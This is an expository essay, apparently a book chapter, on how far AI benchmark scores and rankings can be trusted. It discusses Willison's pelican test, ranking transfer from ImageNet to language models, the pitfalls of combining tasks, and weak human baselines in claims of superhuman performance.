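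Fresh drawings cost more. At maximum effort, one pelican took Fable 5.1 nearly 14 minutes and cost $3.30, so 21 would take almost five hours and cost about $69. At low effort, 21 would cost about $2. It would also help to decide in advance which drawing counts. Willison showed Claude Fable 5.2's best result from five effort settings, but Gemini 4 Carbon has only three. This gives Fable an advantage like the one companies gain on Arena by testing extra variants. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 returned no picture because it ran out of tokens while still planning, and whoever writes the rules would have to decide whether that counts as a loss.

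### Whether companies train for the pelican

Nearly every time Willison posts a pelican, someone complains that AI companies must have trained for it by now. In a 2025 post, he replied that they would get caught, because if a model drew an excellent pelican, he would test it with other animals and vehicles. An OpenAI employee had also denied that the company tries to improve its models' scores on SVG art.

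In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) carried out that check on a much larger scale. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts. Seven models from different companies drew each combination three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

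Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. One would expect a higher rank if companies had worked hard on that drawing, but pelicans and bicycles may just be difficult to draw. The judge found a missing or disconnected part on two-thirds of the bicycles.

Castillo therefore used a regression to adjust for difficulty. Suppose one company's drawings score 0.3 points above the average company's across the grid. If its pelicans on bicycles also score 0.3 points above average, the company shows no special skill at them. If they score 0.8 points above, the extra 0.5 is an unexplained boost. The regression estimated three such boosts for each company: for pelicans on any vehicle, for any animal on a bicycle, and for the exact combination beyond what the other two would predict.

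The boosts for pelicans ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was statistically significant. The boosts for bicycles ranged from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only Gemini's passed the usual 5 percent threshold, and with 21 estimates, about one should pass by chance. The largest boost for the exact combination was +0.35, for GLM-5.2, which was also within the range expected by chance.

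He also looked for signs of a memorised picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which was true of no other combination. But most animals on bicycles face right, and so do most pelicans. If each drawing had a 90 percent chance of facing right, all 21 would do so about 11 percent of the time, so one such case among 48 combinations isn't surprising. Willison (2026), who calls his own benchmark "deeply unscientific", praised the study as far more diligent than his own spot checks.

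The study rules out a large advantage for one company, but not a small one. By Castillo's estimate, the margins of error average about 0.6 points either way, so a company could have raised the scores of its pelicans on bicycles by half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 without his noticing. All the ratings came from one model, and he did not check whether it would give the same drawing the same rating twice. The rating model also belongs to the same family as one of the models it rated. Castillo argues that a bias toward one company's style would raise that company's scores across the whole grid and leave the comparison between its own drawings unaffected. That is right for his question, but such a bias would distort a ranking of the companies based on his grid.

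The regression also can't detect a boost shared by all seven companies, because it measures each company's boost against the average. If all seven had trained equally hard on pelicans riding bicycles, the improvement would be counted as part of how easy that combination is to draw. The 42nd place makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

Castillo also tested only one model from each company. The Qwen model that beat Opus in April was not among them. Topfi reported on Hacker News that this model's drawing of a sloth on a skateboard was barely recognisable, which suggests that it was specially trained to draw the pelican, but it had also drawn Willison a good flamingo on a unicycle. One drawing of each isn't enough to tell, for the reasons given above.

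The study also could not detect whether a company had trained its models on SVG drawings in general, since all 48 combinations would improve together. Castillo finds this more plausible than training on pelicans, and there is some evidence for it at Google. In February 2026, Jeff Dean, one of its senior researchers, posted a video with an animated pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe driving a tiny car. Willison says Google is the only company he knows to have had staff working specifically on SVG. Such training helps anyone who wants SVG drawings, but it makes the pelican a worse guide to a model's other abilities, because a company can improve the drawings without making its models better at other work.

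### A benchmark built from one person's work

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, published a very different personal test eight months before the first pelican drawing. *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) contains nearly 100 tasks from his own past conversations with language models. They include rewriting a Python function in C to make it faster, turning English sentences into database queries and explaining deliberately compressed JavaScript. Most of the tests run the model's code and check the output automatically.

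Willison had no need for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and he chose the task partly because no model was likely to have seen it before. Carlini chose tasks he needed done, and he doesn't care whether a model reasons its way to the answer or remembers it, as long as the answer is right. For the same reason, he types his questions plainly and doesn't search for the wording that gets the best results. He says his benchmark is not a good test of general ability, and calls it "a benchmark for me".

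One of Carlini's tasks also involves a drawing: the model has to write a C program that produces an image file of an American flag. His software runs the program, shows the result to a model that can read images and asks which flag it is. The program passes if the answer contains "United States" or "USA", so a crude but recognisable flag gets the same mark as a perfect one. That would be a poor way to rank two models that can both draw flags, but it is enough for Carlini's purpose, which was to get a short program that writes a valid image file.

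Carlini also finds the models' failures useful. None of the models he tested could identify text in uuencode, an old format for sending files as text, and they were very bad at writing programs in an assembly language he had just invented. The uuencode test couldn't rank the models, since they all failed it, but Carlini learned from it that he should keep doing that task himself.

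## Whether a ranking carries over to other tasks

Carlini took the items for his benchmark from his own work, so he had little reason to ask whether the results would hold elsewhere. Most people who read a leaderboard see that one model beats another on somebody else's questions, and need to know whether it will also do better on their own. The transfer of a score or ranking is the extent to which it holds on other tests or in use.

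Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that rankings transfer well even though scores transfer badly, which makes rankings the "primary scientific export" of machine learning benchmarks. If he is right, comparative claims have an advantage over absolute ones. We would learn something about two networks from the fact that one beat the other, whereas a score of 83 percent would be informative about one set of photographs. Hardt's evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s, and he doubts that the thesis holds for language models. He co-wrote much of the research behind both the thesis and these doubts.

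### Measuring agreement between rankings

Suppose four systems take two tests.

| System | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 62% |
| Q | 74% | 50% |
| R | 70% | 53% |
| S | 55% | 31% |

Every score falls by at least 17 points, so the levels don't transfer. To find out how well the ranking does, we can go through the pairs. Four systems make six pairs, and five of them are in the same order on both tests. Only Q and R swap places. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs:

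τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is five-sixths here.

A high τ can be weak evidence that a ranking carries over. If the second ranking of the four systems were random, τ would still be 0.67 or more one time in six. τ also depends on which systems are compared. Suppose a very weak fifth system comes last on both tests. It adds four pairs in the same order, so τ rises to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, although we know no more than before about Q and R. A study that mixes strong and weak systems will therefore find more agreement than one that compares systems of similar strength.

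### The evidence from image recognition

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its yearly contest used 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest by about 11 percentage points, and for most of the following decade ImageNet was the main test of new image-recognition methods. Researchers compared models on the same test images so many times that the models might have come to fit those images rather than photographs in general.

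In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by rebuilding the test. Like the original team, they took photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, choosing ones uploaded in a similar period. They gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions and sampled 10,000 of the images that passed this check. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which they equate to about five years of progress.

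| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The order stayed almost the same. First place changed, but the old and new leaders have the same new score to one decimal place, and each score has a margin of error of about a point.

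With margins that small, luck can't explain the fall in accuracy. Fitting to the old images doesn't explain it well either, because later models had been through more rounds of tuning and should have lost the most, but they tended to lose less. A one-point difference between models on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest photographs they had collected, so the new images were probably slightly harder. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points and a one-point difference became 1.7 points. On both tests, accuracy fell and the gaps between models widened.

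*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested 16 ImageNet networks on 12 other datasets, including kinds of food, cars, aircraft, flowers and textures. When the researchers froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its output, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets was 0.99. When they continued training the whole network on the new images, it was 0.96. When they kept only the network's design and trained it from scratch, the correlation fell to 0.55, and to 0.29 on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples.

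Kornblith and colleagues obtained the 0.99 correlation after retraining all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings. When they used the versions that other researchers had published, the correlation for frozen networks was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training choices that changed a model's ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. Together, these choices affected accuracy on the new datasets about as much as replacing the worst of the 16 networks with the best.

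*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) went further, with a dataset meant to differ from ImageNet in nearly everything except size. It has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, but none of the categories comes from ImageNet, and no person checked the labels. Software picked the images from a web collection by comparing their captions with definitions of the categories. The study trained six well-known network designs on the dataset from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), with the same tuning budget for each. The best reached about 50 percent accuracy, compared with about 85 percent on ImageNet. The six designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and their improvements over AlexNet were proportionally similar on the two datasets.

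A random ordering of six designs would match this way only once in 720 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the designs span a decade, and researchers had developed all of them for ImageNet. The result is good evidence that large improvements carry over, but much weaker evidence that the ranking of two models released in the same month would.

Salaudeen and Hardt use a thought experiment to explain why a ranking can stay the same when scores fall sharply. They imagine replacing some of a benchmark's labels with random ones. If 40 percent of the labels are random and there are 1,000 categories, a system that used to score 85 percent will score about 51, and one that scored 80 will score about 48. Both tests measure the same ability and give the same order. The noise shrinks the gap from five points to three, so the noisy test needs more items to detect it.

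### Why the inference holds for ranks

Freiesleben and Zezulka use ImageNet to show how many assumptions we need to conclude from a score that computers are getting better at recognising images. They break the claim into three inferences, each with its own conditions.

| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The result holds on fresh items of the same kind | The items are independent of the systems, come independently from one source and are numerous enough |
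| Extrapolation | The result holds on other relevant benchmarks | Results are stable across related problems and data, and results on one metric are informative about others |
| Conceptualization | The result holds for the task in general | The problem describes the task, the data represent its categories and the metric reflects success at it |

They judge generalization well supported for ImageNet, though repeated use of the test images raises some doubt. Extrapolation fails for accuracy levels, since models scored more than ten points lower even on a careful copy of the test. Conceptualization is plausible within limits. Roughly a fifth of the images have more than one reasonable label, but the answer key accepts only one. The contest allowed for this by counting an answer as correct if any of the system's five guesses matched. As a result, a system shown a miniature schnauzer gets full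 marks for guessing miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan, but none for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects in the street.

ImageNet rankings carry over to other tasks better than ImageNet scores do. Models with higher ImageNet scores also tend to do better on other image benchmarks, and different metrics give mostly the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet could track progress in computer vision even though its percentages don't describe performance elsewhere. They limit this claim to the order of the models because the gaps between models shrank when experts allowed several labels per image.

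A simple model shows what the inference about ranks requires. On a suitable scale, write the result of system X on test j as

result = a(X) − d(j) + e(X, j),

where a(X) is the system's general ability, d(j) is the test's difficulty and e(X, j) is any special advantage that X has on that test. The difference between X and Y is then

a(X) − a(Y) + e(X, j) − e(Y, j).

When systems are compared on the same tasks, the difficulty d cancels, as Hardy and colleagues found. We need to know how hard a new test is to predict a system's score on it, but to predict the order of the systems, we only need their special advantages e to be small compared with the gap in ability. Harder photographs and random labels mostly change d. The training choices that Kornblith and colleagues identified changed e, and the ranking stopped transferring.

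### Language models that prepared for different tests

Researchers who compare network designs can train them all on the same data. Developers of language models choose their own training data, however, and some include material that resembles popular benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this practice from leaking the test questions. A developer who adds many multiple-choice exercises to the training data has done nothing wrong, but the model will do better on multiple-choice tests than an equally able model that has seen few such exercises.

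Researchers compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples before GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test.

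Two further experiments support this explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave copies of older models the additional training, and the copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, which recreated the gap between older and newer models. They also looked at two benchmarks that are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the text. Newer models had no lead on these benchmarks until the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple-choice items, so the newer models had probably become better at the multiple-choice format rather than memorised the answers.

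Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the remedy to 24 benchmarks and 61 models. They trained each model on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 separate models, and then ranked the results.

| Average τ between benchmarks | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
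| Pairs within language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Pairs within mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with all others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better roughly 76 percent of the time before the models had equal training, and 88 percent of the time afterward. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The low figures in the middle column are hard to explain by differences in the skills tested, because two mathematics tests agreed barely better than two tests chosen at random.

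Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the shared training did not create all of the agreement by making the models more alike. They measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, before any additional training. Among models that had not been trained to follow instructions, perplexity predicted how well they would do after the additional training, so at least part of the ranking already existed.

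The remedy measures how good each model becomes after further training, but many readers want to know how good it is as released. The remedy suits a firm that will train a model on its own invoices. A firm that will use the model as it comes should look at the ordinary scores, because it benefits if the developer has already taught the model to read invoices. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as released remains useful for this purpose. They also tested only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and outsiders usually can't retrain the leading closed models in the same way.

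Suitable training data is also hard to find. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on 1,000 examples at a time from different mathematical collections. Its accuracy on a single test varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. They train the model first on that example and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The choice of example changed the result by less than a point.

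Wang and Heckel used this method to compare a mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. Those versions led by 27 points on average in published results, but the lead nearly disappeared in this comparison. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came mostly from familiarity with the task. That may go too far, since their method is itself a kind of reasoning training and could close the gap by teaching the original model what the other versions had already learned. A version trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead, so the method doesn't erase every difference.

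### Combining many tasks into one ranking

When benchmarks disagree, an obvious response is to combine them. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores across tasks. Others, such as HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, use only each task's ranking and count how often a model beats the others.

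Counting wins has an odd consequence. Suppose that of two strong models, X wins three of five tasks and Y wins two, so X leads. A weaker model, Z, then joins.

| | Three tasks | Two tasks | Wins before Z | Wins after Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1st | 3rd | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 2nd | 1st | 2 | 7 |
| Z | 3rd | 2nd | – | 2 |

Y now leads because it beat the new system on all five tasks, while X beat it on only three. Neither X nor Y has changed, and X still beats Y on three of the five tasks.

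In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that also applies to combining rankings of models from different tasks. With three or more models, no rule for combining the rankings can meet all four of these requirements: no single task determines the result; if every task ranks X above Y, so does the combined ranking; the order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks rank those two; and the rule works for any set of rankings. Counting wins fails the third requirement.

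Z is not entirely irrelevant, because adding it showed how badly X does on two of the tasks. But that information should not depend on which other systems are entered.

Averaging scores avoids this problem, because adding a system doesn't change the other systems' averages, but it gives more weight to tasks where scores are more spread out. Suppose X beats Y 80 to 70 on one task and loses 58 to 50 on another, so X leads on average, 65 to 64. Replacing half the labels on the first task at random would shrink X's lead there from 10 points to 5 and put Y ahead on average, even though the order on each task would stay the same.

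Zhang and Hardt measured how far such changes could disturb 18 real benchmarks. For benchmarks that count wins, they ranked the top fifth of the models, then searched the other four-fifths for the additions that would disrupt this order most. On more than half of these benchmarks, at least one leading model could move by at least half the length of the table. For benchmarks that average scores, they added random labels to the tasks in the most damaging proportions. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks range from common sense to mathematics, this could reverse the order of 54 percent of all pairs of models. On GLUE, whose language tasks are much more alike, it could reverse 11 percent. Across benchmarks, the more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the less stable the combined ranking was.

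These are worst cases, like Huang and colleagues' removal of two votes from Arena, and some of them required replacing nearly all the labels on a task. But even when at least half of each task's labels stayed intact, 13 percent of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could change order. Any sensible way of combining tasks gives much the same ranking if the tasks rank models similarly, but otherwise the result depends on the weights, as it did for the two Gemini models on FrontierMath. A company that needs a model for programming has no reason to accept a leaderboard's equal weighting of programming and poetry.

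### Whether tests of the same skill agree

Readers usually judge a benchmark's relevance by its label, and expect two tests of reasoning to rank models alike. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Seventeen of the benchmarks are supposed to measure capabilities, such as knowledge or reasoning, and 39 measure aspects of safety, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four because the models' scores were too close together and four because results depended heavily on the format of the answers. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the rankings from the remaining 48. Like τ, it runs from −1 to 1, but the two aren't directly comparable.

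Capability tests with the same label consistently ranked models similarly, but knowledge tests agreed with reasoning tests about as well as they did with other knowledge tests. This partly supports Hardt's thesis, since a ranking on one capability test was a fair guide to the ranking on another, and it also suggests that the labels add little information. A model that does well on a "reasoning" benchmark may be better in general, so its score is weak evidence that it is especially good at reasoning.

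Rankings on safety tests carried over much less well. Correlations between tests of refusal, bias or detection of unsafe content were often close to zero, and sometimes negative. Desai and colleagues don't conclude from this that the tests are bad, since bias, for example, can take many forms that need not occur together. But if a company comes first on one bias benchmark, there is little reason to expect it to come first on another.

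Some tests also seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. One item in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on the reasoning tests than to those on the other bias tests.

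The form of a test often mattered more than its subject. Rankings were more alike between the gender and race questions of a single benchmark than between the gender questions of different benchmarks. In a regression on tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) reports that models near the top of a multiple-choice test about Hinduism fell almost to the bottom when they had to complete passages on the same subject.

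In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) report better agreement. They compared 15 benchmarks with others in the same field and found average τ values between 0.52 and 0.79. Their 11 models ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and models so different in size are easy to put in order, as the very weak fifth system was in the invented example. The mathematics contest AIME 2024 had the lowest value, but it has only 30 questions, so luck alone would cause some disagreement.

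### Relying on a comparison beyond its own test

The lead needed for a ranking to carry over depends on how much the gap between the systems varies from task to task. Suppose X is 3 points better than Y on average, but the gap on any particular task typically differs from that average by 5 points. If these differences follow a bell curve, Y will do better on about 27 percent of new tasks. If X is 10 points better on average, Y will do better on only about 2 percent. Adding more questions of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the gap on the original task, but would not change these percentages.

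Researchers can estimate this variation if a benchmark covers many tasks. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compares 21 speech-recognition models on 50 languages. It resamples the speakers 5,000 times while keeping the languages fixed, and 201 of the 210 pairs of models keep their order in at least 97.5 percent of the draws. When it resamples the languages too, the number falls to 183. The pairs that become uncertain are never more than four places apart, and the leading model stays first in 99 percent of the draws. Someone choosing a model for a language that is outside the 50 but resembles them could therefore trust a wide gap in the ranking, but not a narrow one.

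The conditions of the test should also match those of the intended use. Comparing models as released is a sound way to choose one to use as released, but comparing them after equal training is better for choosing one to train. A ranking from multiple-choice questions needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to long written answers. Even the details of a prompt can matter. Desai and colleagues checked some of their rankings against HELM's, which came from prompts containing worked examples. The average correlation was 0.25 on the four format-sensitive benchmarks and 0.74 on ten others. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both datasets.

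The most direct check is to compare how the same systems rank on both tests. Those systems should be about as close in strength as the ones under comparison, because two tests can agree on models of very different sizes and still rank close rivals differently. The results should also be recent, because the relationship between tests can change. Performance on Willison's pelican-drawing test seemed to track general ability for a year and then stopped.

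If no such results exist, a buyer can run a paired comparison on a sample of its own work. Suppose a firm runs X and Y on the same 100 invoices and finds 21 that only X gets right and 9 that only Y gets right. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4 percent of the time, so this result is better evidence for choosing X than a small lead on a public leaderboard would be.

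## What a claim to match or beat people requires

A claim that a model matches or beats people has to specify more than a comparison of two models does. Suppose a firm has compared two models on its own invoices and wants to know whether the better one beats its clerks. It could give the clerks the same 100 invoices and count their mistakes, but the count would depend on which clerks it tested, how tired they were and whether they had a reason to be careful. Many published claims leave out these details.

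Google announced that Gemini was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. Gemini scored 90.0 percent, and a collection of human baselines by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists the experts at 89.8 percent. The Lab notes that the expert figure is an estimate by the benchmark's authors, not the score of a group of experts who took the test. An estimate a quarter of a point higher would have put the experts ahead of Gemini. Workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, did take the test and scored 34.5 percent.

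### People, conditions and uncertainty

Weak human baselines are common. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to build a framework for judging human baselines, and applied it to 113 of them. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* sums up the failings. Researchers used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different items, and reported scores without uncertainty estimates. Wei and colleagues also published their framework as a checklist for researchers who report such studies.

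In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give a similar checklist for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. They ask AI companies to describe who took part in the human baseline, how the company recruited them, how well they did, how their test differed from the model's and how the company got them to do their best. A company without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer another point of comparison.

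The number of people tested matters, as well as who they are. Suppose five clerks average 80 percent on the firm's invoices, and individual clerks typically differ from that average by 10 points. The standard error of the average is 10/√5, or 4.5 points, so the true average for clerks of this kind could plausibly be between about 70 and 90. A model that scores 86 has beaten the average of these five, but perhaps not the average of clerks in general. Testing 50 clerks would shrink the standard error to 1.4 points, but adding invoices wouldn't help, because this error comes from the choice of clerks. The firm can ignore the error if the five clerks are its whole staff, but a company that advertises its model as better than accountants needs to take it into account.

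A difference within the margin of error doesn't show that a model matches people. Suppose the model scores 78 and the five clerks 80. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the model could still be about 11 points worse or 7 points better. If this counted as a match, a firm could claim one by testing very few people, because a smaller sample widens the margin. To claim a match, the firm should first decide how small a difference it would ignore, say 3 points, and then show that the whole plausible range of differences lies within 3 points of zero. This would take about 45 clerks even if the scores came out identical.

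Giving people and models equal conditions can require treating them differently. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments. Its 24 experts had the same computing power and time as the models, and the same AI model to write their code, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each was also paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Models have already been trained on much of that literature, so the reading probably makes the comparison fairer.

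For each task, *TasteVal* collects attempts from at least two experts and uses the best one as its expert baseline. If two experts and a model are equally good and luck decides the order, the model will come first only one time in three. A model that loses to this baseline on most tasks may therefore still be as good as a typical expert.

Strong opponents also make a win more convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with debate champions and professional canvassers in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI systems were more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. These results don't show that AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor, whose influence depends on trust built over years.

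### Superhuman scores in language understanding

By 2023, AI systems had overtaken the human baselines on many tests of reading and reasoning in English. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where those baselines came from. One of its main examples was SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. People ranked eighth on its leaderboard, and the best systems beat them on six of the tasks.

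On almost every task, people had answered only a small part of the test. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the human score of 89.0 percent came from 100 questions, or 3 percent of the test set. The best of the leading systems scored 92.4 percent on the full set. The standard error of a score of 89 percent on 100 questions is 3.1 points, so a lead of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance. A paired comparison on the same 100 questions would have removed much of this uncertainty without requiring more human answers.

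For most of the tasks, the human baseline also measured a group rather than one person. Several workers answered each question, and the researchers took the majority answer. If each worker is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five will be right 94 percent of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because real workers tend to get the same questions wrong. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the researchers averaged individual scores instead. People got 80.0 percent, and none of the five leading systems beat that. A majority vote would probably have widened the gap.

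Other choices also favoured the systems. Pay for the people tested ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on others, and for some tasks nobody reported it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the gap between people and systems on the worst-paid task. They also found errors in the answer keys. One passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key marks as true the claim that washing your hair with it is bad. A careful reader loses a point, while a system trained on similar items may have learned whatever pattern led to the wrong answer.

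Some of these flaws lowered the human scores and others raised them, so their net effect is unclear, and they don't prove that people were better than the systems. The rankings of systems against each other were more reliable than the comparison with people, because all the systems answered the full test set and were graded with the same faulty key.

### Translations judged by the sentence

A comparison with people can also fail because of how the judges work. In 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. They defined parity as finding no statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations, so a less sensitive test makes parity easier to reach.

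The judges had rated sentences one at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the same human and machine translations as single sentences and as whole documents. The translators preferred the human versions more strongly when they saw whole documents. A system that translates each sentence separately may give one organisation two different names in consecutive sentences, and a judge who sees only one of those sentences can't notice the mistake, because each name is reasonable on its own.

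Microsoft claimed parity in translating news, which people read as whole articles, so parity on isolated sentences was not enough to support the claim. It might have been enough for someone translating a list of product labels.

### Atari and the choice of human player

In the Atari benchmark, AI agents learn to play about 60 video games from the 1970s and 1980s. Scores in one game can run into the millions and in another stay below 30, so researchers put them on a common scale with the human-normalised score:

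normalised score = 100% × (agent − random)/(human − random).

A normalised score sets random button-pressing at 0 percent and the human baseline at 100 percent. Suppose random play earns 100 points in some game, the human 1,100 and the agent 2,100. The agent's normalised score is (2,100 − 100)/(1,100 − 100), or 200 percent, which sounds clearly superhuman.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) pointed out that the usual human baseline was closer to a beginner than to the best players. They looked up the world records for 58 of the games, and the median record was about 4,400 percent on the usual scale. If the record in the example is 45,100 points and we set that record as 100 percent, the agent scores 2,000/45,000, or 4.4 percent.

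The results were very similar for Rainbow, then the leading algorithm. Its median score was about 200 percent when measured against the usual baseline and 4.2 percent when measured against the records, only two of which it beat. The comparison with the records may have been unfair, because the record holders had played for hours while Rainbow's games stopped after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore retrained and tested Rainbow without that limit, under stricter rules. Its median was 2.8 percent, and it beat three records.

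Both baselines are valid. An agent that falls short of a human record may still be better than most people, because a record is the best result of perhaps thousands of attempts by devoted players. But "superhuman" suggests better than any human, so that claim requires beating the records.

Changing the baseline can reverse the order of two agents' average scores across games, though not their order on any one game, because it multiplies both agents' scores on that game by the same factor. In the following example, random play scores zero in both games.

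| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average, usual baseline | Average, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 200 | 100 | 150% | 10.5% |
| Agent Y | 100 | 300 | 200% | 6.5% |
| Usual human baseline | 100 | 100 | | |
| World record | 1,000 | 10,000 | | |

Y leads when scores are measured against the usual human baseline, but X leads when they are measured against the records, because the record in Game 2 is so high that Y's success there adds little to its overall score. A researcher who only wants to rank agents may therefore still depend on a human baseline without noticing, because the baseline sets how much each game counts.

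### ARC-AGI and what counts as solved by humans

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, which makes the human baseline central to the benchmark.

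Two people tried the hidden tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI and scored 97 and 98 percent. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes a separate study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64 percent on a public set of tasks. Ten workers were assigned to each task, and at least one of them solved it in 99 percent of cases. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with far more computing power. It therefore beat the average online worker but not the two original testers, though the task sets differed.

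The organisers tested people much more thoroughly for the second version. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 407 participants in supervised 90-minute sessions. Each participant received $115 to $150, plus $5 for every task solved. A candidate task went forward only if at least two people solved some part of it within two attempts, and each task in the final evaluation sets had been solved by at least two people. It is therefore true that people solve 100 percent of the tasks, but only because the organisers would have removed any task that fewer than two people solved.

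This rule allows quite hard tasks. If each person has a 30 percent chance of solving a task and ten people try it, there is an 85 percent chance that at least two will succeed. Two successes are enough for the task to count as solvable by humans, even though most people fail it.

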